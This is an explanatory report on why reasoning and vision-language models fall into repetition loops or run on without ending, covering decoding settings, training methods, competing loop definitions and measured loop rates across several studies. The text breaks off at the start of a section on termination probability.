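# Repetition and unbounded drift in reasoning models and vision-language models

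## How these models write, and why repetition is an old problem

Language models write text one small piece at a time, and sometimes they repeat the same wording until they reach a length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The problem came from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Twelve letters, A to L, are split at random into six pairs, and each pair is put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, but when it turned to how a pair becomes a word, it kept restating in nearly identical sentences that "the word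 is the two letters in order" and never gave an answer.

Failures of this kind occur in reasoning models, such as this one, and in vision-language models, which take images or video along with text and produce text. Some outputs repeat their wording exactly, while others drift on without repeating or reaching an end. Both failures are easier to understand with some knowledge of how these models generate text.

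### One token at a time

The unit of output is the token, a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A decoding rule picks one of them, the program adds it to the sequence, and the longer sequence becomes the input for the next step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

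$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Everything the model has written, including its mistakes and repetitions, shapes what it writes next. The generation procedure has no separate step that checks whether a paragraph has already appeared, and no way to erase text. A model can write that an earlier line was wrong, but the line stays in the input.

The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. If the model gives token $l$ the score $u_l$, its probability at temperature $t$ is

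$$p_l=\frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k/t)}$$

Dividing the scores by $t$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 each probability is squared, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.46, gives the middle column below.

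| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy (temperature 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.600 | 0.783 | 1 |
| "But" | 0.300 | 0.196 | 0 |
| "Now" | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0 |

Now let "So" be the word that opens yet another restatement, and let the same choice come up ten times with unchanged probabilities. The model would restate all ten times with a chance of 0.6% at temperature 1 and 8.6% at temperature 0.5. Under greedy decoding it would do so every time. (Operators can also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used.)

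Generation stops when the decoding rule selects the end token, a special token in the vocabulary that marks the end of the output, or when the output reaches the token cap, a length limit that the operator sets. Greedy decoding selects the end token only if it scores higher than every other token. As long as the next token of a repeated passage scores higher, the repetition continues until the output reaches the cap.

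### How a model learns to reason at length

Most of a language model's training uses maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. At each position, the model receives the real preceding tokens, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. Developers do this first on vast amounts of web text and books, then on curated examples of requests and good responses. The model learns where to place the end token the same way, from where the examples stop.

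A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer, with a marker between the two. Its developers can train it by maximum likelihood on worked traces, which are solutions written out with their intermediate steps. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more probable.

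The Chinese company DeepSeek described both in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first model, R1-Zero, it used reinforcement learning alone. The training program sampled 16 outputs per question at temperature 1 and checked the final answers by rule, for instance by running code against test cases. It then compared each output's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

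Training made outputs with a positive $A_i$ more probable and outputs with a negative $A_i$ less probable. The reward measured the answer's correctness and the output's format but not the content of the chain of thought, so a correct answer received the same reward after ten redundant checks as after one.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and its outputs grew steadily longer. Reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" rarely appeared early in training, then spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek had doubled the token cap from 32,768 to 65,536 at around step 8,200, so the higher cap may have contributed to the spike.

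DeepSeek trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in more stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand worked traces from R1-Zero, filtered to remove repetition and other faults. It then used reinforcement learning, followed by supervised training on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning traces, and then more reinforcement learning.

Developers mostly train small reasoning models by a shorter route, distillation, in which a student model learns from text written by a teacher model, usually a larger one. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters. The student of DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher solved 47.0%. In still smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME results, and responses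 tended to become repetitive as they grew longer.

The OpenThinker3 models were trained by distillation. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics, with traces written by the larger model QwQ-32B. The 1.5-billion-parameter version that got stuck on the two-letter words was trained the same way. Alibaba's Qwen3 family appears in many looping experiments, and its models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters acquired their reasoning mode through fine-tuning and distillation from the family's largest models, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). Much of the evidence on looping therefore comes from distilled models, which can differ from their teachers in unintended ways.

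### How a model takes in an image

A vision-language model puts two parts in front of a language model. An image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A projector, often a small neural network, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for its tokens. The language model, here called the language backbone, receives the projected patches and the tokens of the question as one sequence and writes the answer token by token. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as the standard design.

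*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a version of the open model LLaVA-More, a typical example. Its encoder divides each 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and its backbone is Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The patches come first in the sequence, so every token of the answer can draw on all of them.

Developers differ in how much of the backbone they retrain. In LLaVA-style training, they fine-tune it on pairs of images and text. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains only the projector, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged, and the language model takes in the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". The backbone therefore has the same parameters as the text-only model, and any tendency to repeat that comes from them.

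Vision-language models differ from text-only models in their input. The image contributes a fixed number of vectors at the start, and only text is added as the model writes. With 576 patches and a short question, the image makes up nearly the whole sequence when the model writes its first token and about a tenth of it after 5,000 tokens. This smaller share does not by itself show that the image loses influence, but experiments on text-only models cannot address the difference.

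### From GPT-2 to long chains of thought

Repetition drew wide attention well before reasoning models existed. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times. Greedy decoding produced such an ending in 73.66% of cases. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step and favours those with the highest total probability. With 16 candidates, it produced a repetitive ending in 28.94% of cases, compared with 0.28% for the human originals. One beam-search output, about a herd of unicorns in the Andes, kept repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico.

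The measurements suggest that the search was not missing better text with a higher probability. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 as the minimum. It was 1.50 for the greedy outputs and 12.38 for human text. Because the model assigned its own loops a much higher probability than human text, a more thorough search for probable text would have made the output worse.

Drawing at random from the full distribution cut repetition to 0.22% but gave incoherent text, with a perplexity of 22.73. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Its output was close to human text in both repetition (0.36%) and perplexity (13.13). The method is now a common setting called top-p.

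Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that decoding was not the only cause of repetition. They argued that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text is never the most predictable text, and that larger models trained to predict one word at a time were unlikely to solve the problem. For a few years the evidence seemed to contradict them. Pipis and colleagues recount that looping became less severe as models grew and the data for instruction tuning (training on requests with good responses) improved. But size and data changed together, so the decline does not show that size alone would have been enough. The task also changed from continuing web documents, which can go in any direction, to answering requests, which narrow down what a good answer contains. Holtzman and colleagues had already noted that repetition is less of a problem in translation and summarisation, where the input constrains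 the output. By that argument, a model that transcribes a scanned page should be fairly safe from repetition, since the page determines nearly every word.

Severe looping came back with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues point to their chains of thought, which contain backtracking, reflection and restatement by design. Going back over a step is often useful, and training on such traces teaches a model to do it. A model that returns to the same step twenty times is overusing a behavior found in its training text. Greedy decoding makes this worse, as it did for GPT-2. DeepSeek found that long-output models repeated themselves more under greedy decoding, so it evaluated DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 instead.

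Older models sometimes loop too. Pipis and colleagues found that some small instruction-tuned models without long reasoning do so, though less than the reasoning models of the same families.

### What a loop costs

The most direct harm is wasted computation. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), the reasoning model Nemotron-4B's responses to hard problems fell into two groups. Some finished within 2,000 tokens, and 88% of those were correct. Others ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, and 0.6% of those were correct. The long responses probably came from harder problems, so their length may not have caused the failures, but the extra computation still produced almost no correct answers. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) calls the pattern "doomlooping" and found that repetition within the chain of thought rises with its length. Some increase is natural because longer texts reuse more phrases,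 but Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, repeated itself most on the tasks where it scored worst.

A model can also run out of tokens before it answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ran seven open reasoning models on programming tasks with a cap of 32,000 tokens, shared between the reasoning and the program. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the outputs hit the cap while the model was still reasoning, so there was no program to test. Of all the outputs that ended this way, 94% contained a loop. One model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, used roughly 300,000 tokens per correct answer. When the researchers cut its reasoning off at a set point and made it answer, that fell to 61,000. Both figures need some caution because the researchers chose the best cut-off after seeing the results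 and used greedy decoding throughout, which favours loops.

Repetition is harder to catch when a model runs unattended. A person at a screen notices the fifth identical sentence and presses stop. A script processing thousands of documents overnight lets the loop run to the token cap, and the operator pays for every token. The script then stores the output, which for a transcription may be half a page that looks fine. Even rare loops add a lot to the bill. If an ordinary answer takes 2,000 tokens and the cap is 32,000, one looping output in fifteen doubles the total cost.

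Lowering the cap limits that damage, but it also cuts off long reasoning that would have succeeded. In experiments by Twist and colleagues, some outputs reached an answer after more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and 99% of these contained no loop. A 16,000-token cap would have prevented all of those answers.

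## How loops are counted and how often reasoning models fall into them

Published loop rates for language models range from less than 0.1% of responses to more than 90%. Much of this variation comes from differences in models, tasks and decoding settings, but a looser threshold for what counts as a loop can by itself raise a model's rate more than tenfold.

### What counts as a loop

Pipis and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, call a response looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. A program can check this by sliding a 30-token window along the text and counting how often each sequence turns up. The repeated wording can be shorter than the window. If a sentence of 12 tokens repeats back to back, the window shows the same 30 tokens at every twelfth position, and the count reaches 20 after

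$$30+19\times 12=258$$

tokens, or between 21 and 22 copies of the sentence.

This rule misses repeated passages longer than 1,500 tokens, because the study capped the reasoning models' output at 30,000 tokens, too few for such a passage to appear 20 times. It also misses semantic loops, in which the same steps or claims come back in different wording, because it counts only exact repeats. OpenThinker3-1.5B went through a semantic loop on the two-letter-word problem before its sentences became nearly identical.

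Pipis and colleagues chose a strict threshold after trying looser ones. The table shows the share of responses that count as looping under five thresholds, with greedy decoding on AIME problems. The R1-Distill models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the two OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B.

| Model | 10 tokens, 10 times | 10 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 40 times | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times |
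|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89% | 80% | 77% | **76%** | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 58% | 52% | **49%** | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 47% | 41% | **37%** | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 38% | **30%** | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72% | 37% | 16% | **10%** | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 16% | 6% | **4%** | 3% |

The share of QwQ-32B responses counted as looping rises from 4% to 49% when the threshold drops to a 10-token sequence appearing 10 times. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the looser rule flagged and found that nearly all were harmless. For instance, a long solution might repeat the expression $(33/(2\sqrt{14}))y$ through many lines of algebra. Such false positives also hide differences between models. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than seven times as often as its teacher under the strict rule, but less than twice as often under the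 loosest one.

A stricter rule of 60 repeats changes the results less. The order of the models within each family stays the same, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's looping rate falls from 37% to 22%, below that of OpenThinker3-1.5B. Perhaps its loops begin later or repeat longer passages, which would leave less room for 60 copies before the cap.

Other papers measure repetition differently, so their figures are hard to compare with these. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that 46% of the answers from a 27-billion-parameter model contained a repeated sequence of eight units, but only 4–6% contained loops or whole-sentence repetition. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) counts a response as repetitive if some line occurs at least five times in the last 2,000 characters. Several of its student models write their final answer repeatedly, which raises their repetition scores.

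The simplest rule uses only the length of the response. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) caps responses at 16,384 tokens and counts any of at least 16,000 as a loop. By this rule, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 46 problems (9.2%) under greedy decoding and on 16 (3.2%) under sampling. Only eight of those 16 problems also produced loops under greedy decoding. A length rule cannot distinguish a loop from long reasoning that never repeats. It may still be a fair substitute for checking for repetition under greedy decoding, since Twist and colleagues found loops in nearly all the outputs that were cut off mid-reasoning.

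### Nine open models on contest mathematics

The rates in the table come from a larger experiment by Pipis and colleagues, who gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 7,200 responses per model. They applied no repetition penalty so that they could isolate the effect of temperature.

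All nine models looped at low temperature. Of the three not in the table, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 54% of its greedy responses, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning in 43%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had some additional reinforcement learning, in 45%. Looping became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Even then, the smaller models wrote longer responses than the larger ones, and the OpenThinker3 students wrote longer responses than their teacher.

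The greedy rates are less precise than they would be if all the responses were independent. Greedy runs on the same problem differ only because of small numerical differences in the computation. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue one unfinished solution greedily five times, they got two distinct texts. Twenty greedy responses to one problem are therefore far from 20 independent observations, and it is safer to treat each rate as a result on 60 problems. A rate of 37% then has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The fall from 76% to 37% between the smallest and largest distilled Qwen models is much too large to be noise, but the gap between OpenThinker3-7B and its teacher, 10% against 4%, is only about six problems against two or three.

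Pipis and colleagues found the same overall pattern on a second benchmark, which makes it more credible. They sampled four responses per question at each of three temperatures from the Qwen and OpenThinker3 families on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and students looped more than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues interpret the gap between student and teacher as a sign of imperfect learning, and they tested this idea with small networks trained on paths through star-shaped graphs. Their October 2026 revision corrected an error in those graph experiments that did not affect the results on the open models.

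Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems of each exam by a model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and kept the five easiest and the five hardest, which gave 20 easy and 20 hard problems over the four exams. They then compared looping at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Ranking the problems by accuracy at temperature 0 would have labelled some as hard partly because the model looped on them, since a response that loops until the cap usually contains no answer.

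Unlike the other models, the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. Pipis and colleagues read their responses and found that the models often solved the problem, presented the answer, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". A model that loops after finding the answer has more chances to do so on problems it can solve. The Phi-4 models also differ from the others in their training, since they learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini rather than from DeepSeek-R1 or a Qwen model. Pipis and colleagues offer this only as a preliminary explanation. Still, the case shows that a model can loop after it has finished the mathematics, as well as when it is stuck on a hard step.

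### Repeated digits and repeated sentences

Contest problems were not written to cause loops. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a benchmark that is meant to. LoopBench has 700 items, 100 for each of seven tasks, which GPT-5 wrote and the researchers filtered. Three of the tasks are arithmetic at high precision: square roots digit by digit, long division, and Newton's method for higher roots. The other four require the model to keep track of a changing state:

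- Truth-teller puzzles, such as 30 people in a circle who each make a claim about the next three.
- Logic puzzles in which people work out hidden numbers from what others say they do not know.
- The Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between rods one at a time.
- Shortest paths through a grid with obstacles, in up to several dimensions.

A system instruction tells the model to write out every step, which makes full answers to some items extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi example has 20 disks and needs 1,048,575 moves, although the prompt also allows a clear description of the pattern.

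Duan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a group of one or more digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, a block of one or more whole sentences repeats more times than a threshold they chose by trial. They ran the open models with a mild repetition penalty of 1.1 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, and used the default settings for models accessed through online services. The table gives the lowest and highest loop rates in each group of models, with the open models at temperature 0.6.

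| Group | Models | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, base (no instruction tuning) | 3 | 13.5–20.6% | 0.2–2.1% |
| Open, instruction-tuned | 5 | 17.9–25.0% | 0–2.9% |
| Open, reasoning | 12 | 9.1–29.9% | 4.3–44.9% |
| Online service, reasoning off | 6 | 6.7–19.4% | 0–1.4% |
| Online service, reasoning on | 6 | 4.4–18.6% | 0.3–4.9% |

Numerical loops occur at broadly similar rates in every group, while statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. The last two rows give the closest comparison because they compare each provider's reasoning mode with its ordinary mode. With reasoning on, statement loops were more frequent for all six providers, and numerical loops were less frequent for five of the six. Some of the differences are tiny, such as the rise in statement loops from none to 0.29%, or two items in 700, for both Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's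 Claude Opus 4.1. The rate for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose more, from 1.4% to 4.9%.

Reasoning models differ less clearly from other models at low temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B produced statement loops on 7.4% of items, and Google's base model Gemma 2 27B did so on 8.3%. The larger Qwen3 reasoning models had similar rates of 7.1% and 7.6%.

The numerical rates should be read with more caution, because a correct answer can be repetitive. Duan and colleagues set the limit at 500, saying that no item requires more than 500 digits. Yet one of their example items asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001. That root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that encodes each digit as a separate token would exceed the limit by answering correctly. If many items are like this, the benchmark overstates how often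 models fall into numerical loops. These loops also occur outside the arithmetic tasks, since the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B produced them on 51% of items at temperature 0.1 and only 43% of the items are arithmetic.

LoopBench is a stress test, and its rates don't reliably show how often models loop in ordinary use. At temperature 0.6, no open model looped on more than three of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. On a sample of 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in many fields, the highest looping rate was 7.5%.

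Temperature also makes a large difference on LoopBench. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 92% of items at temperature 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0, counting both kinds of loop. Most of the drop came from statement loops, which fell from 61% to 4%. Numerical loops fell less, and in Phi-4-reasoning they became more common as the temperature rose, from 20% to 28% and then 39%. A higher temperature therefore does not reduce every kind of loop in every model, at least in the range Duan and colleagues tested.

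### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models loop less and that students loop more than the teachers they were distilled from. Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation between looping and either size or distillation, and they attribute looping to how models generate text rather than to limited capacity. The two sets of results look less contradictory when sorted by model family and kind of loop. The LoopBench rates below are again at temperature 0.6.

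| Family | Size | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| | 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| | 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| | 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| | 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

Statement loops become rarer as models get larger in both families. But in Qwen3, numerical loops become more common with size, so the total barely changes.

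Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the difference in tasks. The loops that Pipis and colleagues describe in AIME solutions are repeated sentences, and the two studies mostly agree on those. With digits, looping rises with model size in Qwen3 but not in the distilled Qwen models. One possible reason for the rise in Qwen3 is that larger models follow the instruction to write out hundreds of digits, while smaller ones stop early. Comparing how many digits each model writes before it loops or stops would test this explanation.

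A model's family predicts how often it loops better than its size does, and an effect of size is visible only within a family. Duan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which learned from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, looped on only 15% of items, compared with 50% for the four times larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But the two models differ in their starting point and training text as well as their size. Pipis and colleagues also found that OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less under greedy decoding than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

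The measured effect of model size depends on the sampling temperature. On LoopBench, the total looping rate falls by 25 percentage points between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill-Qwen at temperature 0.1, by 12 at 0.6 and by 5 at 1.0. The larger model loops less at all three temperatures, so temperature cannot explain the disagreement, but it can make the difference harder to see. The absolute rates of the two studies are not comparable. Duan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 17% of the 2025 AIME problems at temperature 0.1, while Pipis and colleagues found that it looped on 49% of the 2024 and 2025 problems at temperature 0. The repetition penalty, the small difference in temperature, the choice of problems and the definition of a loop could all have contributed to this gap.

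*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examines failed solutions to 2025 AIME problems. It defines a reasoning loop by its content, as a model repeatedly resuming from a point that it has already found to be wrong. Consistent with the first measurement above, the share of failed solutions with such a loop fell as model size increased, under both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
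|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44% | 28% |

The count covers only failures, so the trend cannot come simply from larger models solving more problems. If anything, this restriction should make larger models look more prone to loops, because the problems they still fail are on average harder, and harder problems tend to cause more loops.

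Researchers disagree about distillation mostly because they compare different things. Pipis and colleagues compare students with their own teacher. Duan and colleagues point to a distilled model that loops little, but that model may still loop more than its teacher. Comparing it with Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B, at 29%, does not test the effect of distillation either, because Qwen3-8B is also distilled. Qwen3-14B is distilled too, so comparing it with Qwen3-8B is a cleaner test of size, and statement loops are about half as frequent in the larger model.

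Within a model family, larger models probably produce fewer repeated sentences. The evidence comes from a handful of families, most of them built on Qwen models, and it doesn't suggest that loops disappear above some size. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still looped in more than a third of its responses on the AIME with greedy decoding.

### Newer models and everyday settings

Most of the models above, including the closed ones in LoopBench, date from 2024 and 2025, but a few reports from 2026 give rates for newer systems. *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026 by Liquid AI, a developer of small language models, gives loop rates before a retraining step meant to remove loops. An early checkpoint of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B looped on 10.2% of hard mathematics and coding prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B looped on 22.9% of test prompts under greedy decoding.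 The company also saw considerable looping at temperature 0.67.

Liquid AI counts a loop when a section of text repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. This threshold is much lower than 20 copies of a 30-token sequence, so these rates cannot show whether the newer models loop more or less often than those of 2025. The first figure also describes an unfinished model that users would not have encountered. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a report on an earlier and smaller model, gives a rate of 15.74% partway through training and 0.36% by the end.

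Loops also occur in larger models outside mathematics. *ExpConCAD* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn written descriptions of shapes into computer-aided designs. When the system used Qwen3.5-27B, the model repeated itself until it filled its context, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, in 10% of samples, and in 8.5% when the system had no store of past experience. These loops were more likely in cases that needed complex reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced no such loops in the same system.

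The rates are much lower when models solve problems within their ability at the settings their developers recommend. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, gave three models the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, with 30 responses per problem, a temperature of 0.6 and a cap of 65,536 tokens. Two were reasoning models from Nvidia, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, and both answered about 96% correctly. The third, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, is not a reasoning model and answered 76% correctly. Of the 45,000 responses, 31 reached the cap, and 25 of those ended in text that repeated with an exact period, a rate of about one such loop in 1,800 responses.

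Six of the capped responses came from the Llama model, even though 99% of its responses took no more than about 2,000 tokens. Chen used the square of a response's length as a rough measure of the computation it required, and by that measure these six responses made up 60% of the Llama model's total. The last 11 of its 15,000 requests took more than half of the running time.

Nemotron Super reached the cap 16 times and the smaller Nemotron Nano 9 times, a difference too small to show whether size matters. The smallest model Chen planned to include, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, might have been more informative, but it has no rate because Chen stopped its run after three hours. Long outputs had slowed the run to about 1.2 requests per minute, with about 10,400 requests left.

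## Output that never ends or loses its way without repeating itself

Some outputs reach the token cap without looping. In Chen's runs on MATH-500, 6 of the 31 capped responses did not end in periodic text, and Twist and colleagues found no loop in 6% of the outputs that ran out of tokens while still reasoning. Other outputs end normally but drift from the task or the facts. A program that searches for repeated wording would miss both kinds.

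### Four problems and a hard case

A response is non-terminating if the model reaches the token cap without producing the end token, whatever the response contains. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sent artificial prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a cap of about 20,000 tokens. In nearly every response that reached the cap, hidden reasoning had used all the tokens and the model returned no visible text, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those responses looped.

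In a semantic loop, a model repeats the same steps in different words. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table, treating rotations as the same, when three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. The model treated the three as one block and got 720, which is correct. It then fixed Pierre's seat and got 240, which is the number of seatings with Pierre between the other two. It kept comparing the two methods, and was still getting 240 in the thirteenth round of reconsideration. In the twentieth, it got 480. Semantic loops can also turn into exact ones. Duan and colleagues found that the reasoning began to repeat in meaning well before the wording repeated.

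Drift produces new text that leads away from the task or the facts. *Know When to Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024), not the 2026 paper of the same name, gives an example from Meta's Llama 2. The model wrote a biography of a rugby league player named Steve Cummins and listed the clubs he had played for. It got the first fact right and made up the rest. Every sentence was fluent and on topic, and a check for repetition would have passed the text.

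Reasoning can also be long without going wrong. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model got the right total, three, almost at once, then reconsidered the phrase "half that much" three times before giving the same answer. The extra reasoning wasted tokens but did no other harm. Reinforcement learning can also lengthen outputs, as it did for R1-Zero, so length alone is poor evidence of failure.

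A model that keeps reversing a small decision is harder to classify. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repeatedly fix the same program, showing it only the current version each time. The model changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` in one round and reversed the change in the next. Both times, its explanation mistakenly criticised the version that was not in the program. Each response was short and ended normally, so neither contained a loop, but the sequence of responses repeats exactly and has no end. Anyone claiming that a model loops therefore needs to specify whether they mean one output or a chain of calls.

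*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning differently, into direct answering, effective reflection, excessive reflection and persistent looping. Excessive reflection revisits similar issues after progress has stopped, much like a semantic loop, while persistent looping repeats identical content until the budget runs out. The paper's classifier is based on how a model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output. It averaged 89.8% across five models on micro-F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. One of its three inputs is the length of the output so far, which may account for part of that score. The scheme has no category for drift. A made-up biography would count as direct answering, because that label does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

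Automatic measures have similar gaps. According to *ARBOR* (2026), researchers have measured overthinking by the number of solution rounds after the first correct answer, and underthinking by the share of tokens spent after the model abandons its first correct step. None of the measures it reviews records how a step depends on earlier ones, information that would help separate a useful check from a redundant one.

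### What reaching the cap shows

A run that doesn't end on its own is cut off at the operator's token cap or the model's context limit, so calling it "unbounded" is always an inference from its behaviour up to that point. A passage that has repeated 500 times will probably repeat again, although each copy lengthens the input and could in principle end the loop. The inference is weaker when the model is still producing new text at 32,000 tokens, because it might have stopped at 33,000.

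The bug-fixing cycle is an exception. The model's only input is the program, and under greedy decoding the same program always produces the same response, apart from numerical noise. Once an earlier version of the program returns, the same sequence of versions must follow again, so the cycle continues for as long as someone keeps calling the model.

Eshra and colleagues measured length and repetition separately and found that the two rates can differ widely. They prompted ten open models with strings of 40 tokens drawn at random from a small model's vocabulary, using greedy decoding, so the results are not rates for everyday use. Phi-4-reasoning passed 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts it received, while Qwen3-14B did so on an estimated 0.4%. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning wrote heavily repetitive responses to 5.7% of one set of prompts but passed 20,000 tokens on only 0.13% of them, so most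 of its repetitive responses must have ended on their own.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B showed the reverse pattern on another set of prompts. It passed 20,000 tokens on 8.6% of them, and only 0.09% of its responses counted as heavily repetitive. This looks like non-termination almost without loops, but the repetition threshold is very strict. The score is

$$r=1-D_2D_3D_4,$$

where $D_n$ is the share of sequences of $n$ tokens in the response that are distinct. A response counts if $r$ is at least 0.99, which requires each share to be about 0.22 if all three are equal. A response that looped through its whole second half would have shares near 0.5 and a score of about 0.88, so it would not count. On prompts built from a different small model, the gap nearly closed, with 7.2% of responses over the length threshold and 5.0% over the repetition threshold.

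A higher cap does not remove the uncertainty, because some responses still passed the length threshold when Eshra and colleagues raised it to between 32,768 and 100,000 tokens. They also tested two commercial models at the providers' default sampling settings. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort passed 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort did so on 0.03%. These figures are hard to compare because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude.

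### When output is certain to end

The theory of non-termination starts from the probability of stopping at each step. Let $s_t$ be the probability that the model produces the end token at step $t$, given that it has not done so earlier. The probability that it is still writing after $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{still writing after } n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-s_t).$$
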